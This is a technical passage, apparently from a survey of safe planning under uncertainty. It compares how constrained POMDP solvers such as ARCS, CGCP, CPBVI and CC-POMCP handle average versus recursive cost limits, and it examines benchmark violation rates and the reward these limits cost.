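The backup sets a node's $k$ to one more than the smallest $k$ among the nodes its chosen action can lead to, so a single uncertified branch limits the guarantee at the root, however unlikely that branch is. If no action fits the remaining budget, ARCS sets $k$ to 0.

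Ho and colleagues' lemma overstates what a finite $k$ at a leaf guarantees. It concludes that the policy is at least $k$-admissible, but their definition of that term counts all future cost, including cost after step $k$. In the example with $d = 5$, a policy whose true cost is 1 at every step has an expected total of 10, which is over budget from the beginning, yet the lemma gives $k = 6$. This value guarantees only that the running total stays within the budget for six steps. The problem does not arise when $k = \infty$, because admissibility requires exactly that the running total never exceed the budget.

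ARCS stops when the root has $k = \infty$ and the upper and lower bounds on its reward differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance the designer chooses. Ho and colleagues prove that if ARCS stops under this condition, its policy is admissible and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best admissible reward. If time runs out first, ARCS can return its best policy so far, along with the value of $k$ at the root.

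### Why ARCS may never stop

There is no proof that ARCS always stops. Ho and colleagues say this is because some problems need an infinitely deep search and the estimate of the admissible horizon is conservative.

A small example shows how conservative it can be. Suppose there is one state and one action, which costs 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 10. The total discounted cost is exactly 10, so the only policy is admissible. The remaining budget after the first step is (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10, and it stays at 10.

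With the true $C_{\max}$ of 1, the lemma would certify this policy at once, but ARCS instead uses an upper bound that a linear program can find. This bound is the highest expected *total* cost of the minimum-cost policy from any belief. It is 10 here, so ARCS needs a remaining budget of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to certify a leaf. Each new layer of the tree extends the guarantee at the root by one step, but the guarantee never becomes infinite.

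Some slack in the budget would fix this. With a budget of 15, the remaining budget starts 5 above the future cost of 10. Discounting increases that surplus by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step, so the remaining budget passes 100 after 28 steps, and ARCS could then certify the leaf. But a policy tree that deep has about 268 million leaves in a problem with two possible observations at every step.

ARCS works best when the agent can reach a point after which it incurs no further cost. In the cave, that happens when the rover leaves the tunnel. The other test would not help there, because the discount factor is so close to 1 that the test would require $d$ to be more than a million times $C_{\max}$. In Ho and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, only listening has a cost, so the agent can avoid further cost by opening doors without listening. A machine that needs costly maintenance indefinitely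 is a much harder case.

Gan and Mandal's value-set iteration always terminates and applies to problems in which the agent sees the state and each state has its own limit on future cost. For each state, the algorithm keeps a set of possible pairs of expected reward and expected cost, starting with every pair in the possible range. It then repeatedly removes pairs that exceed the state's cost limit and pairs that no choice of action can produce from the pairs remaining at the next states.

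The sets could become ever more complicated, so the algorithm describes them by points on a grid. Each round that changes anything removes at least one of the finitely many grid points, so the process ends. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The resulting policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\delta$ at every history.

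A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1, the grid spacing is 0.005 and each state has about 16 million grid points, so Gan and Mandal's implementation computes only the corners of each set. It also cannot take a POMDP directly as input, because it needs a finite list of states and an agent can usually reach infinitely many beliefs.

The problem becomes harder if the agent must choose its action from the current state alone. Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal policy of this kind is NP-hard, even if small violations are acceptable. Their own policy depends on the history, but the agent doesn't need to store it, because it keeps a target pair of future reward and cost and updates the pair after every step.

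### Equal beliefs with different budgets

Much of SARSOP's speed comes from storing plans compactly. It represents each plan as an α-vector, which lists the plan's expected value from each state. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief. A good plan found at one belief therefore also gives a lower bound on the best value at every other belief, with little extra computation.

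ARCS can store the minimum-cost policy this way, but not the plans in its tree. A plan that is admissible with a remaining budget of 6 may not be admissible with a budget of 1. A vector of expected costs is not enough to determine admissibility, because the average can be within budget while one history exceeds it. ARCS therefore treats the same belief with two different budgets as two separate nodes and repeats the computation for each.

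In the tiger problem, for example, if the agent hears the tiger once on the left and once on the right, its belief returns to where it started. An ordinary solver has already dealt with that belief, but ARCS has to search again because the cost of listening twice has changed the remaining budget.

To see how much this matters, Ho and colleagues raised the budget to 1,000, so that cost no longer restricted any policy and all three solvers in the table were solving the same problem. CGCP, the column generation planner of Walraven and Spaan, also benefits from α-vectors because it calls SARSOP repeatedly.

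| Problem | Time | SARSOP reward | CGCP reward | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 300 s | 1.93 | 1.90 | −1.4 |
| RockSample(5,7) | 300 s | 23.9 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| RockSample(5,7) | 1,000 s | 24.0 | 24.0 | 15.3 |

On RockSample(5,7), more time closed the gap for CGCP but hardly helped ARCS. The three solvers earned the same on the smaller problems: the cave, the three tunnels and RockSample(4,4).

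Any policy admissible with a budget of 1 is also admissible with a budget of 6 at the same belief. A solver could therefore copy a certified lower bound on reward from the smaller budget to the larger one, and an upper bound from the larger to the smaller. ARCS, however, passes bounds only from a node to its parent. Ho and colleagues suggest searching for finite-state controllers, which are policies with a fixed amount of memory, as a more compact alternative.

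### The same bookkeeping for an average limit

Kim and colleagues' CPBVI (constrained point-based value iteration) tracked a remaining budget before ARCS did. It calls this budget the "admissible cost" and updates it in the same way, to $(d - C(b,a))/\gamma$. CPBVI collects pairs of beliefs and remaining budgets. At each pair, it solves a linear program to find the mixture of stored plans that maximizes reward while keeping the average cost within the remaining budget $d$.

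During planning, CPBVI gives every observation the same budget, as an RC-POMDP does, but only to save computation. Without this restriction, the solver would have to consider every combination of plans across the observations. Kim and colleagues write that ideally they would not impose it, but they keep it because it worked well enough in practice.

When the agent acts, CPBVI again enforces the limit only on average. The linear program may mix a plan that costs more than $d$ with one that costs less, and the agent then draws one of them at random. After the draw, CPBVI replaces $d$ with the expected cost of the chosen plan, which hides any violation of the original limit. In a small problem with a budget of 0.95, the agent acts at once with probability 0.95, and the reset then raises its budget to 1, exactly what the action costs.

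Reusing plans also makes it possible again for low costs on some histories to offset high costs on others. CPBVI may have given every observation an equal budget at the belief where it found a plan, but when it reuses that plan at another belief, the linear program checks only the plan's average cost.

When Ho and colleagues tried CPBVI on the three-tunnel problem, it violated the recursive limit in 90% of runs. Its mean cost was 1.62 against a budget of 1, so it also exceeded the average limit. They used only 30 belief points to keep the running time down, so the approximation may have caused some of the overrun.

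Kim and colleagues criticised the earlier solver of Isom and colleagues for discarding every plan that exceeded the budget at any stage of the calculation. They argued that a limit on long-term cost doesn't have to hold at every step, which is correct for an average limit.

### One multiplier for the whole tree

Solvers that plan everything in advance scale poorly to large problems. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP, an online planner that needs only a simulator of the environment. On a version of RockSample with about 7.4 million states, its mean cost was 0.69 against a budget of 1.

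Before each action, CC-POMCP simulates many possible futures from the current belief and records them in a tree. At every history $h$ in the tree, it keeps running averages $Q_R(h,a)$ and $Q_C(h,a)$ of the reward and cost that followed each action. It picks the next action to simulate by maximising

$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(h,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits. The last term favours actions that it has rarely tried, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly. After each simulation, CC-POMCP adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing the estimated cost at the root with the budget, and every node then uses the new value.

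A single multiplier can miss plans that need caution first and risk later. Suppose the budget is 1 and there is no discounting. The agent can take a reckless route, with reward 10 and cost 2, or go to a junction. From the junction it can take a cautious route, with reward 1 and no cost, or a moderate route, with reward 4 and cost 1.

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the cautious route is worth 1, the moderate one $4 - \lambda$ and the reckless one $10 - 2\lambda$. The moderate route beats the cautious one only if $\lambda$ is below 3, and it beats the reckless one only if $\lambda$ is above 6. No value of $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the search alternates between the cautious and reckless routes.

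Stocco and colleagues use a similar small tree to argue that one global multiplier is myopic. They call the plan it misses, the moderate route, optimal, but that depends on the constraint. In a C-POMDP, a coin flip between the cautious and reckless routes also has an average cost of 1 and earns an average of 5.5, so the planner is right to ignore the moderate route. The moderate route is best under a recursive limit, because the reckless route is then inadmissible even as one outcome of a coin flip.

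After the agent acts, CC-POMCP also has to set a budget for its next search. When the agent does not randomise, the pseudocode of Lee and colleagues subtracts the action's cost and rescales for discounting, whatever the agent observes. RC-POMDPs use the same update. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) call this update unsound because it can leave the agent with a budget that no policy can meet, even though the original plan satisfied the average limit. The update is correct for a recursive limit, but CC-POMCP's search does not account for it when choosing the action.

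Threshold UCT, Kurečka and colleagues' planner, estimates the whole trade-off between reward and cost at each node instead of using a single weight on cost. It then gives each outcome the budget that the plan assigned to it. The method is for problems with a visible state. In one such problem, a simulation of a maintenance vehicle in Manhattan, CC-POMCP was so cautious that it took almost no jobs, and Threshold UCT collected up to ten times as much reward.

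However, a better solver for the average constraint does not make rare histories safer. If Threshold UCT used beliefs as states, it would give the cave rover a budget of 8 after a "rocky" reading, and the rover would drive in. Threshold UCT would also discard the moderate route in the example above, because a mixture of the other two earns more at the same average cost.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes CVaR-MCTS, a 2025 tree-search planner that instead limits conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. It also uses a Lagrange multiplier and is for problems with a visible state.

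### A multiplier at each history

Stocco and colleagues give every history in the tree its own multiplier, $\lambda(h)$. During each simulation, the planner works out the remaining budget as it moves down the tree, using its current estimates of the cost of each action. At each history it visits, it then updates

$$\lambda(h) \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda(h) + \alpha\,\big(Q_C(h,a) - d(h)\big)\big\},$$

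where $\alpha$ is a step size. If the expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget at that history, the price there goes up. A new node starts with its parent's multiplier.

In the example with three routes, the price at the junction falls as long as the search keeps choosing the cautious route, because that route uses none of the budget. Once the price drops below 3, the search switches to the moderate route. At the root, the reckless route exceeds the budget, so the price rises until it passes 6. The agent then goes to the junction and takes the moderate route.

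The method suits RC-POMDPs well, and Stocco and colleagues suggest using it for them. However, it doesn't impose the recursive constraint, because a high penalty on cost discourages high-cost actions without forbidding them. The planner may also randomise between actions of nearly equal value, but an admissible policy can do this only if each action leads to an admissible continuation.

They tested the idea on three problems. In LightDark, the agent must visit a lit area to find out where it is before heading for a goal, and it must avoid a high-cost region. Spillpoint is the carbon storage problem. For these two, they added local multipliers to the planner of Jamgochian and colleagues, which extends CC-POMCP to continuous spaces.

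| Problem | Budget | Runs | Reward, global | Reward, local | Over budget, global | Over budget, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | 100 | −4.83 | −16.17 | 59% | 27% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | 100 | 30.31 | 28.00 | 10% | 2% |
| Spillpoint | 0 | 10 | 3.90 | 3.93 | 80% | 90% |

LightDark gives the best evidence for local multipliers. The mean cost was 0.017 with local multipliers and 0.092 with a global one, while the rewards differed by much less than their standard errors of about 7.5. The difference in violations was only eight runs, but the agent's first moves also favor local multipliers. The largest safe first step was 5 units. With local multipliers, the agent took that step in 82% of runs and never took the 10-unit step. With a global multiplier, it took the 5-unit step in 65% of runs and the 10-unit step in 9%, close to its violation rate of 10%.

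The tiger result is harder to interpret. The drop from 59% to 27% is far too large to be chance, and it came from the agent listening before it opened a door. But both planners already met the average budget of 0.9, with mean costs of 0.66 and 0.30, and the one with local multipliers earned 11.34 less reward. Opening a door immediately appears to fit the budget in expectation, so a recursive limit would probably allow it too. Stocco and colleagues count the result as an improvement because they prefer fewer overruns to more reward.

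The results on Spillpoint show no benefit, since 80% and 90% differ by only one run when each figure comes from ten runs. Stocco and colleagues expected little difference on this problem. When the budget is zero, a high penalty on cost is right at every history, so one global multiplier is enough.

Local multipliers have no anytime safety guarantee, so if the search stops early, the action it returns may exceed the limit. They can also take longer to converge because each one must do so separately.

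This is a particular weakness on rare histories. The planner simulates each observation at the rate its model predicts, so if a history follows an action with probability 0.001, 10,000 simulations of that action update the multiplier at that history only about ten times. The multiplier may still be close to the value it inherited. If the agent does reach that history, it can run a full search from there, but by then there may be no action left that fits the budget. ARCS is slower but more thorough. Its random walks pick every observation with equal probability, and it does not stop while any leaf under the chosen policy, however rare, is uncertified.

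## How often violations occur and how much reward the remedy costs

Most of the available figures on violation rates and lost reward come from a benchmark study by Ho and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2024). They compared CGCP, which plans under an average budget, with ARCS, which enforces the limit at every history. Each solver had 300 seconds to plan. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, for up to 20 steps, and recorded the discounted reward, the discounted cost, and whether the remaining budget $d(h)$ ever became negative. If it did, the run counted as a violation, however small the overrun.

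| Problem | Budget | Violation rate, CGCP | Violation rate, ARCS | Reward, CGCP | Reward, ARCS | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 0.51 | 0 | 12.00 | 10.00 | 17% |
| Tiger | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.69 | −5.75 | 4.06 points |
| RockSample(4,4) | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 10.43 | 6.52 | 37% |
| RockSample(5,7) | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 11.98 | 11.77 | 2% |
| RockSample(7,8) | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 10.78 | 6.61 | 39% |
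| Three tunnels | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 36% |

The policies with an average budget crossed the recursive limit in 36% to 75% of runs, and the ARCS policies never did. In four of the six problems, the ARCS policies earned between a sixth and two fifths less reward. The loss in RockSample(5,7) is smaller than its standard error of about 0.24, so it could be zero. A percentage loss isn't meaningful for the tiger problem because both rewards are negative.

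Ho and colleagues also ran the tiger problem with a budget of 1.5. CGCP earned −62.1 and ARCS −75.1, so the recursive limit lowered reward by about 13 points. Halving the budget lowered each solver's reward by at least 60 points. In this problem, the size of the budget affects reward far more than whether it applies on average or at every history.

### Where the reward goes in the three tunnels

The three-tunnel problem is a larger version of the cave example. The tunnels end in rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and contain rocks with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Any rocks cover the two steps just before the reward. Driving over them costs 1 per step, so the tunnels have expected costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0 before the rover observes anything. The budget is 1.

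CGCP enters the first tunnel 51% of the time, even after observing rocks there. That is close to the violation rate of 0.50, so these entries probably account for most of the violations. When Ho and colleagues raised the sensor's accuracy from 80% to 95%, the violation rate was still 0.49.

ARCS never enters the first tunnel. It chooses between the second and third depending on whether it observes rocks in the second. A simple calculation comes close to its score by assuming that the rover gets one reading of the second tunnel, which is right 80% of the time.

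- With probability 0.56 the reading is "clear". The chance of rocks falls to 0.14 and the expected cost to 0.29, so the rover may enter.
- With probability 0.44 the reading is "rocky". The chance of rocks rises to 0.73 and the expected cost to 1.45, so the rover has to take the third tunnel.

Discounting lowers the reward of 2.0 to 1.92. If the tunnels are equally long, the other two rewards become 1.44 and 0.48. The policy then earns 0.56 × 1.44 + 0.44 × 0.48 = 1.02, and ARCS earned 1.03. (The real sensor becomes more accurate as the rover approaches, so the match is partly luck.)

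ARCS had a mean cost of 0.44, which leaves more than half the budget unused. Under an average budget, the planner could use the rest by sending the rover into the second tunnel after some of the "rocky" readings. The recursive limit doesn't allow this, because entering would have a cost of 1.45 at that history. Randomizing the choice doesn't help either. The only other option is the third tunnel, which has no rocks and a much smaller reward, so the planner can't use the remaining budget.

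This unused budget accounts for most of the lost reward. A rover that always takes the second tunnel, whatever the reading, has an average cost of 0.8 and earns 1.44. It meets the average budget without a coin flip and never enters the first tunnel. Therefore, about 0.41 of the 0.58 gap between CGCP and ARCS comes from turning away from the second tunnel after a "rocky" reading, and the remaining 0.17 comes from giving up the first tunnel, where CGCP's behaviour looks worst.

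The same figures show the size of the incentive to avoid warnings. Without a sensor, the rover could take the second tunnel under the recursive limit, because its expected cost would stay at 0.8. It would earn 1.44, about 40% more than ARCS earned with the sensor.

### The price of the constraint and the weakness of the solver

The reward lost to the recursive constraint is the best reward under an average budget minus the best reward under a recursive one. The benchmark instead compares the rewards that two solvers reached in 300 seconds. Either solver may have fallen short of its optimum, so the true loss could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

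Only the cave example gives an exact figure for the reward lost to the remedy, which is 2 out of 12. The figure is exact because both optimal policies can be worked out by hand and both solvers found them.

For the other problems, the earlier test with a budget of 1,000 helps to some extent, because only the solvers differ there. In the tiger problem, ARCS earned 3.3 less than CGCP. The measured loss at a budget of 3 was 4.06, so weak search could explain most of it. (The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the high-budget figures are bounds that the solvers computed, and the others come from simulations that stop after 20 steps.)

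The 2% loss in RockSample(5,7) is less reassuring in light of the high-budget test, where both solvers were still far from the best reward after 300 seconds. They may likewise have scored about the same at a budget of 1 because neither had made much progress toward the best reward.

The three solvers agreed on the three-tunnel problem at the high budget, which makes the 36% loss on that problem the most credible figure after the cave example. But every policy is admissible at that budget of 1,000, so ARCS had none to rule out. The test therefore omits the harder task of searching for reward while proving admissibility, which ARCS must do under a tight budget.

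This seems to have hurt it badly in two of the RockSample problems. On a much larger grid that Ho and colleagues also tried, RockSample(11,11), with 247,809 states, CGCP and ARCS both produced a policy that ignores the rocks and drives straight to the exit, for a reward of 5.987 and no cost. That reward is $10 \times 0.95^{10}$, which fits an exit reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95. On a grid seven squares wide, the rover needs at most seven moves to leave. If the exit reward and discount are the same there, driving straight out earns at least $10 \times 0.95^6 = 7.35$, which is more than the 6.61 ARCS earned in RockSample(7,8).

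The gap is wider in RockSample(4,4), where driving straight out would earn at least 8.15 and ARCS earned 6.52. That bound holds whether the grid is 4 × 4 with four rocks or 5 × 5 with three, which better fits the listed 201 states and eight actions. Both shortfalls are more than three standard errors. A policy that never incurs a cost is always admissible under the recursive constraint, so the constraint cannot be why ARCS earned less than such a policy.

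CGCP fell short on RockSample(4,4) too. Its mean cost was 0.51, about half the average-cost budget. In the high-budget test, it found a policy with a reward of 16.9 and a cost of 2.4. Following that policy a quarter of the time and the original one otherwise would give a mean cost of 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.98, which is within the budget, and a mean reward of about 12 instead of 10.43.

In RockSample(4,4), the best reward is at least 12 under the average budget and at least 8.15 under the recursive one. Neither optimum has a useful upper bound, so the measured loss of 37% could be too high or too low. The benchmark supports a reward loss of 17% in one small example and perhaps about a third in another, but not a general estimate of how much reward is lost by improving safety.

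### What the violation rate counts

Ho and colleagues count violations by the recursive criterion, which ARCS enforces but CGCP does not. ARCS had zero violations, as expected, because it had certified its policy as admissible in all of these problems before the simulations began. CGCP did well by the criterion it was given, with mean costs within sampling error of the budget or below it.

CGCP's violation rates still show that policies with an average budget often exceed the recursive limit in standard test problems, not only in an example built to make them do so. Ho and colleagues conclude that stochastic self-destruction is intrinsic to the C-POMDP. The cave example proves that the formulation permits it, but how often it happens also depends on the solver. Ho and colleagues also tested Exp-Gradient, another solver for average budgets. In RockSample(4,4) it earned 10.38, practically the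 same as CGCP, but its violation rate was 0.30 instead of 0.51. Neither solver favors the policy with fewer violations when two policies earn about the same.

A violation counts as self-destruction only if the agent had an action within the budget and took another one. The violation rate doesn't measure whether such an action existed. In the cave example it did, because the rover could turn away. In the other problems, earlier choices or bad luck may have left the agent no way to stay within the budget in some of the overruns.

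The tiger problem has the highest violation rate, 0.75, but it's poor evidence of dangerous behaviour. In this version, only listening has a cost, and the harm from meeting the tiger counts as negative reward. An agent that exceeds the budget has listened too often, which makes it less likely to open the wrong door. This is a real violation if listening uses a scarce resource, but the agent isn't ignoring a warning to earn more reward.

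The violation rate also doesn't measure how large the overruns are. CGCP had the same rate of 0.51 in the cave example and in RockSample(4,4). In the cave, the benchmark used the sensor with 85% accuracy, so each violation had an expected cost of 8.5 against a budget of 5. In RockSample(4,4), the mean cost over all runs was also 0.51. If 51% of runs cost more than the limit of 1, those runs alone account for that mean, so the typical overrun must have been close to zero. Exp-Gradient violated the limit in every run of the tiger problem with a budget of 3, but its mean cost was 3.22, an average overrun of 7%.

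A high violation rate limits how severe the violations can be on average. As with a single rare history, if a policy meets the average budget and a share $v$ of its runs are violations, those runs can have an average cost of at most $\hat{c}/v$. This is 1.3 times the budget for a rate of 0.75 and 2.8 times for a rate of 0.36. An average budget allows fifty-fold overruns on a history with probability 0.01, but overruns that large could not be typical of the violations in any of these problems.

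Violation rates from different studies can't be compared directly. Stocco and colleagues, for example, count runs whose realised cost exceeded the budget, including runs that went over by chance, which the recursive limit allows.

The problems are small, ranging from 2 states in the tiger problem to 12,545 in RockSample(7,8). Each RockSample problem uses a single layout of rocks, generated from a fixed random seed. The standard errors therefore measure how much runs vary on one layout, not how much results would vary across layouts.

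The reported results also contain some errors. For a version of CPBVI without randomisation, the main table gives a reward of −9.49 in the tiger problem with a budget of 3, but the appendix gives −178. The appendix also lists a mean cost of 3.08 and no violations for the same solver in RockSample(4,4). These two figures can't both be right with a budget of 1. The rows for CGCP and ARCS agree between the two tables, so the main comparison is probably sound.

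### A test on rare histories

The worst case for an average budget is a warning that almost never occurs, but these experiments show only what policies do after common warnings, not on rare histories. In the cave, the "rocky" reading occurs half the time. In the three-tunnel problem, an 80% accurate reading of the first tunnel would be "rocky" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose a warning has probability 0.001, and a dangerous action after it adds 30 to the expected reward and 10 to the expected cost. In 1,000 runs, the warning would appear about once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would not appear at all. Avoiding the dangerous action would lower the mean reward by 0.03, which is too small to detect when the standard error is 0.19, as it is for CGCP's mean reward in RockSample(7,8).

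More runs would help, but estimating the violation rate to within about 10% would take around 100,000 of them. It would be better to start simulations from the rare history itself, or to calculate its probability and conditional cost directly from the policy. For each history over the limit, the results should include

- the probability of the history
- its conditional cost, and the lowest conditional cost that any policy could achieve from there
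- the extra reward that the policy earns by not choosing the cheapest option.

The difference between the two conditional costs is the avoidable harm, which is closer than a count of runs to what Ho and colleagues mean by self-destruction. The extra reward matters because a planner gains nothing from acting dangerously merely because a history is rare.

A good test would also vary the probability of the warning and keep everything else the same. If the warning becomes ten times rarer, the violation rate falls to about a tenth, even if the agent responds to the warning in the same way. The policy would look much safer by its violation rate, although its conditional cost after the warning would not have changed.

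The reward lost to a recursive limit could be very different on rare histories, depending on whether the agent still has a safe option once the warning arrives. If it does, the loss is the probability of the warning times the extra reward from the dangerous action, or 0.03 in the example above. Protecting against rare disasters would then sacrifice very little reward.

If no safe option is left, the agent has to avoid the whole route. In the earlier example, a shortcut has a 1% chance of a landslide that costs 20, and the budget is 1. If the shortcut normally earns 5 more than the safe road, an agent under the recursive limit gives up nearly all of that 5, however unlikely the landslide is. A benchmark therefore needs problems of both kinds and should report their results separately, because a combined average would not describe either kind.

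More recent work doesn't include such a test. Gan and Mandal illustrate their limit on future cost with a single problem of 4 states and 5 actions. They plot how the set of achievable combinations of reward and cost shrinks as the limit tightens, but they don't compare this with the results under an average budget. Zaccaria and colleagues keep the average budget, and their guarantees bound only how far the expected cost from the start exceeds it.

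## Other constraints applied along the history

Under an average cost limit, low costs on common histories can offset danger on a rare one. Ho and colleagues' recursive constraint is one of several rules that prevent or at least limit this. The rules can be compared on a fuller version of the earlier example, in which one history has probability 0.01.

A robot gets a warning with probability 0.01 and then chooses whether to drive on or stop. Stopping has zero cost but earns less reward, and damage has a cost of 101. If the robot drives on, the risk of damage is 50% after the warning and about 0.5% without it. The expected costs are therefore 50.5 and 0.5, as before, and their average, weighted by probability, is 1. With a budget of 1, the robot may drive on after the warning under a C-POMDP but not under an RC-POMDP.

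### A long-run limit on every run

The sample-path constraint, which Haviv favoured in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, suits systems that run indefinitely. It requires

$$P_\pi\left(\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t,a_t)\;\le\;\hat{c}\right) = 1.$$

The average inside the brackets runs over time within a single run, so a low-cost run cannot make up for a high-cost one. Chong and colleagues point out that a policy meets this constraint from its starting state exactly when it meets it from every state it can reach, so rare states get no extra allowance. In "Squander or save", the lottery winner may no longer squander the money. In a companion example, "Yacht or not", winners and losers can both choose to buy a yacht, but the constraint permits only the winners, who can afford one, to do so.

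For some problems, Chong and colleagues get the same result by using a separate ordinary expected-cost constraint for each group of states that the system never leaves once it enters. Each constraint counts only the time spent in its group. The probability of ending up in that group multiplies the whole constraint, so it doesn't affect whether the policy meets the constraint.

Whether the robot may drive on after the warning depends on what happens next. If driving on leads to a place where the robot incurs 50.5 per step forever, 1% of runs exceed the limit and the constraint forbids it. But if the robot makes endless trips and gets the warning on 1% of them, every run has a long-run average of 1, and the robot may drive on each time. A single accident doesn't count, because a cost of 101 averages to zero over an endless run. The constraint prevents offsetting between runs but allows it between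 histories within the same run.

Ross and Varadarajan worked out much of the theory in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). They studied communicating processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They prove that if some policy meets the constraint, a nearly optimal one can choose its actions from the current state alone, and they find it with linear programming. If the limit is on expected cost instead, all such policies may perform much worse than the optimal policy. Their follow-up, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), extends the existence result to systems with regions the agent cannot leave.

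A small example shows why the result guarantees only near-optimality. One region has a cost of 2 per step and a high reward, another has no cost and a low reward, and the limit on average cost is 1. With an expected-cost limit, the agent can choose a region by coin flip at the start and stay there. With a sample-path limit, it has to divide its time between the two regions in every run. If travelling between them earns no reward, switching less often always earns slightly more, but an agent that never leaves the costly region breaks the limit.

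The constraint often leaves no feasible policy, as in Haviv's own example. It also applies to realised cost, so a tiny chance of a hidden fault with permanently high cost is enough to rule out a plan.

### The same risk threshold in every state

A limit on future risk, applied again in every state, also works for runs that end. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this rule with applications such as autonomous driving in mind. Their agent sees the state, and a run can end in failure. Let $P^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward. With a threshold $\theta$, the agent should choose

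$$\pi(s) \in \begin{cases} \arg\max\limits_{a:\,P^\pi(s,a)\le\theta} Q^\pi(s,a) & \text{if at least one action has } P^\pi(s,a)\le\theta,\\[4pt] \arg\min\limits_{a} P^\pi(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In other words, it takes the most rewarding safe action, or the least unsafe one if none is safe.

The rule does not depend on the probability of reaching $s$. With a threshold of 0.1 and the robot's belief as its state, the robot must therefore stop after the warning, no matter how rare the warning is. But $P^\pi(s,a)$ still averages over later outcomes, including dangers that the agent cannot avoid once they appear. A road with a 1% chance of an inescapable landslide adds only 0.01 to the risk, so the agent may take it.

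The rule is also circular, because whether an action is safe depends on what the agent does later, which in turn depends on which actions are safe. Lee and colleagues give a two-state example in which no policy satisfies the rule.

The agent starts in state 1 and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.7 and the opposite way otherwise. Moving left from state 1 ends in failure, and moving right leads to state 2. The agent has no choice in state 2, where it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to state 1 with probability 0.7. Every move has a reward of −1, so shorter runs earn more. Choosing left always earns more than choosing right because failure ends the run quickly. The threshold is 0.85.

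| Choice now | Choice on later visits to state 1 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0.82 |
| Left | Left | 0.89 |
| Right | Left | 0.73 |
| Right | Right | 0.59 |

The first figure, for example, is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.82.

Policy iteration evaluates the current policy, improves it, and repeats. Suppose it starts with a policy that always goes right. Going left now has a risk of 0.82, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm switches to always going left. The risk is then 0.89, which is too high, so it switches back. The estimated risk of going left is then 0.82 again, so the algorithm alternates between the two policies forever.

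Lee and colleagues stop this by accumulating the constraints. An action counts as safe only if it has passed every test so far. Going left fails the test in the second iteration, so the policy always goes right from the third iteration onwards.

The drawback is a much more cautious policy, with a failure risk of 0.59 when the threshold allows 0.85. With Lee and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, always going right has an expected reward of −2.99. An agent that went left on its first visit and right on all later ones would have an expected reward of −1.85. Its risk would be 0.82 at first and 0.59 afterwards, so it would meet the threshold throughout. Lee and colleagues rule this policy out because they want one fixed action per state. It would also be vulnerable to re-planning, because on its second visit the agent would have the same reason to go left "just once". An agent that goes left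 every time has a risk of 0.89, which exceeds the threshold.

Accumulating constraints is risky when the early estimates are poor, because one bad guess can exclude a good action permanently. Lee and colleagues therefore test each action over longer and longer horizons instead. The probability of failing within one step doesn't depend on later choices, so they begin there. An action stays available only if

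$$\max_{n\le N}\hat{P}^n(s,a)\le\theta,$$

where $\hat{P}^n$ estimates the probability of failure within $n$ steps. In the two-state example, left passes for horizons of up to four steps, with a risk of at most 0.847, and fails at five steps with 0.878. The set of available actions can only shrink, so it eventually settles. To save computation, each estimate reuses the one before it, which typically overstates the risk and makes the policy more cautious still.

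They also tried the method on a grid with a cliff. For thresholds around 0.8, ordinary value iteration kept switching policies and underestimated their risk, so it accepted some that exceeded the threshold. The new method, with a horizon of 15, had neither problem. A follow-up, *Uniformly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2023), derives an update rule that is provably stable but gives even more conservative policies. It then relaxes the rule with a heuristic that remains stable on the two-state example and is less conservative than either earlier method.

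### A limit on the share of bad histories

For robots with hidden state, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, set two numbers. The robot's belief should give a probability of at least $\delta$ to being safe, and this should hold throughout the next $L$ steps on a share of at least $1-\epsilon$ of observation sequences:

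$$P_\pi\Big(\Pr(\text{safe}\mid b_i)\ge\delta \;\text{ for all } i=k,\dots,k+L\Big)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon.$$

In a companion paper, *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) contrast this with averaging over observations, which ignores how the values are distributed. They also connect it to value at risk, a quantile that marks where the worst outcomes begin but does not measure how bad they are.

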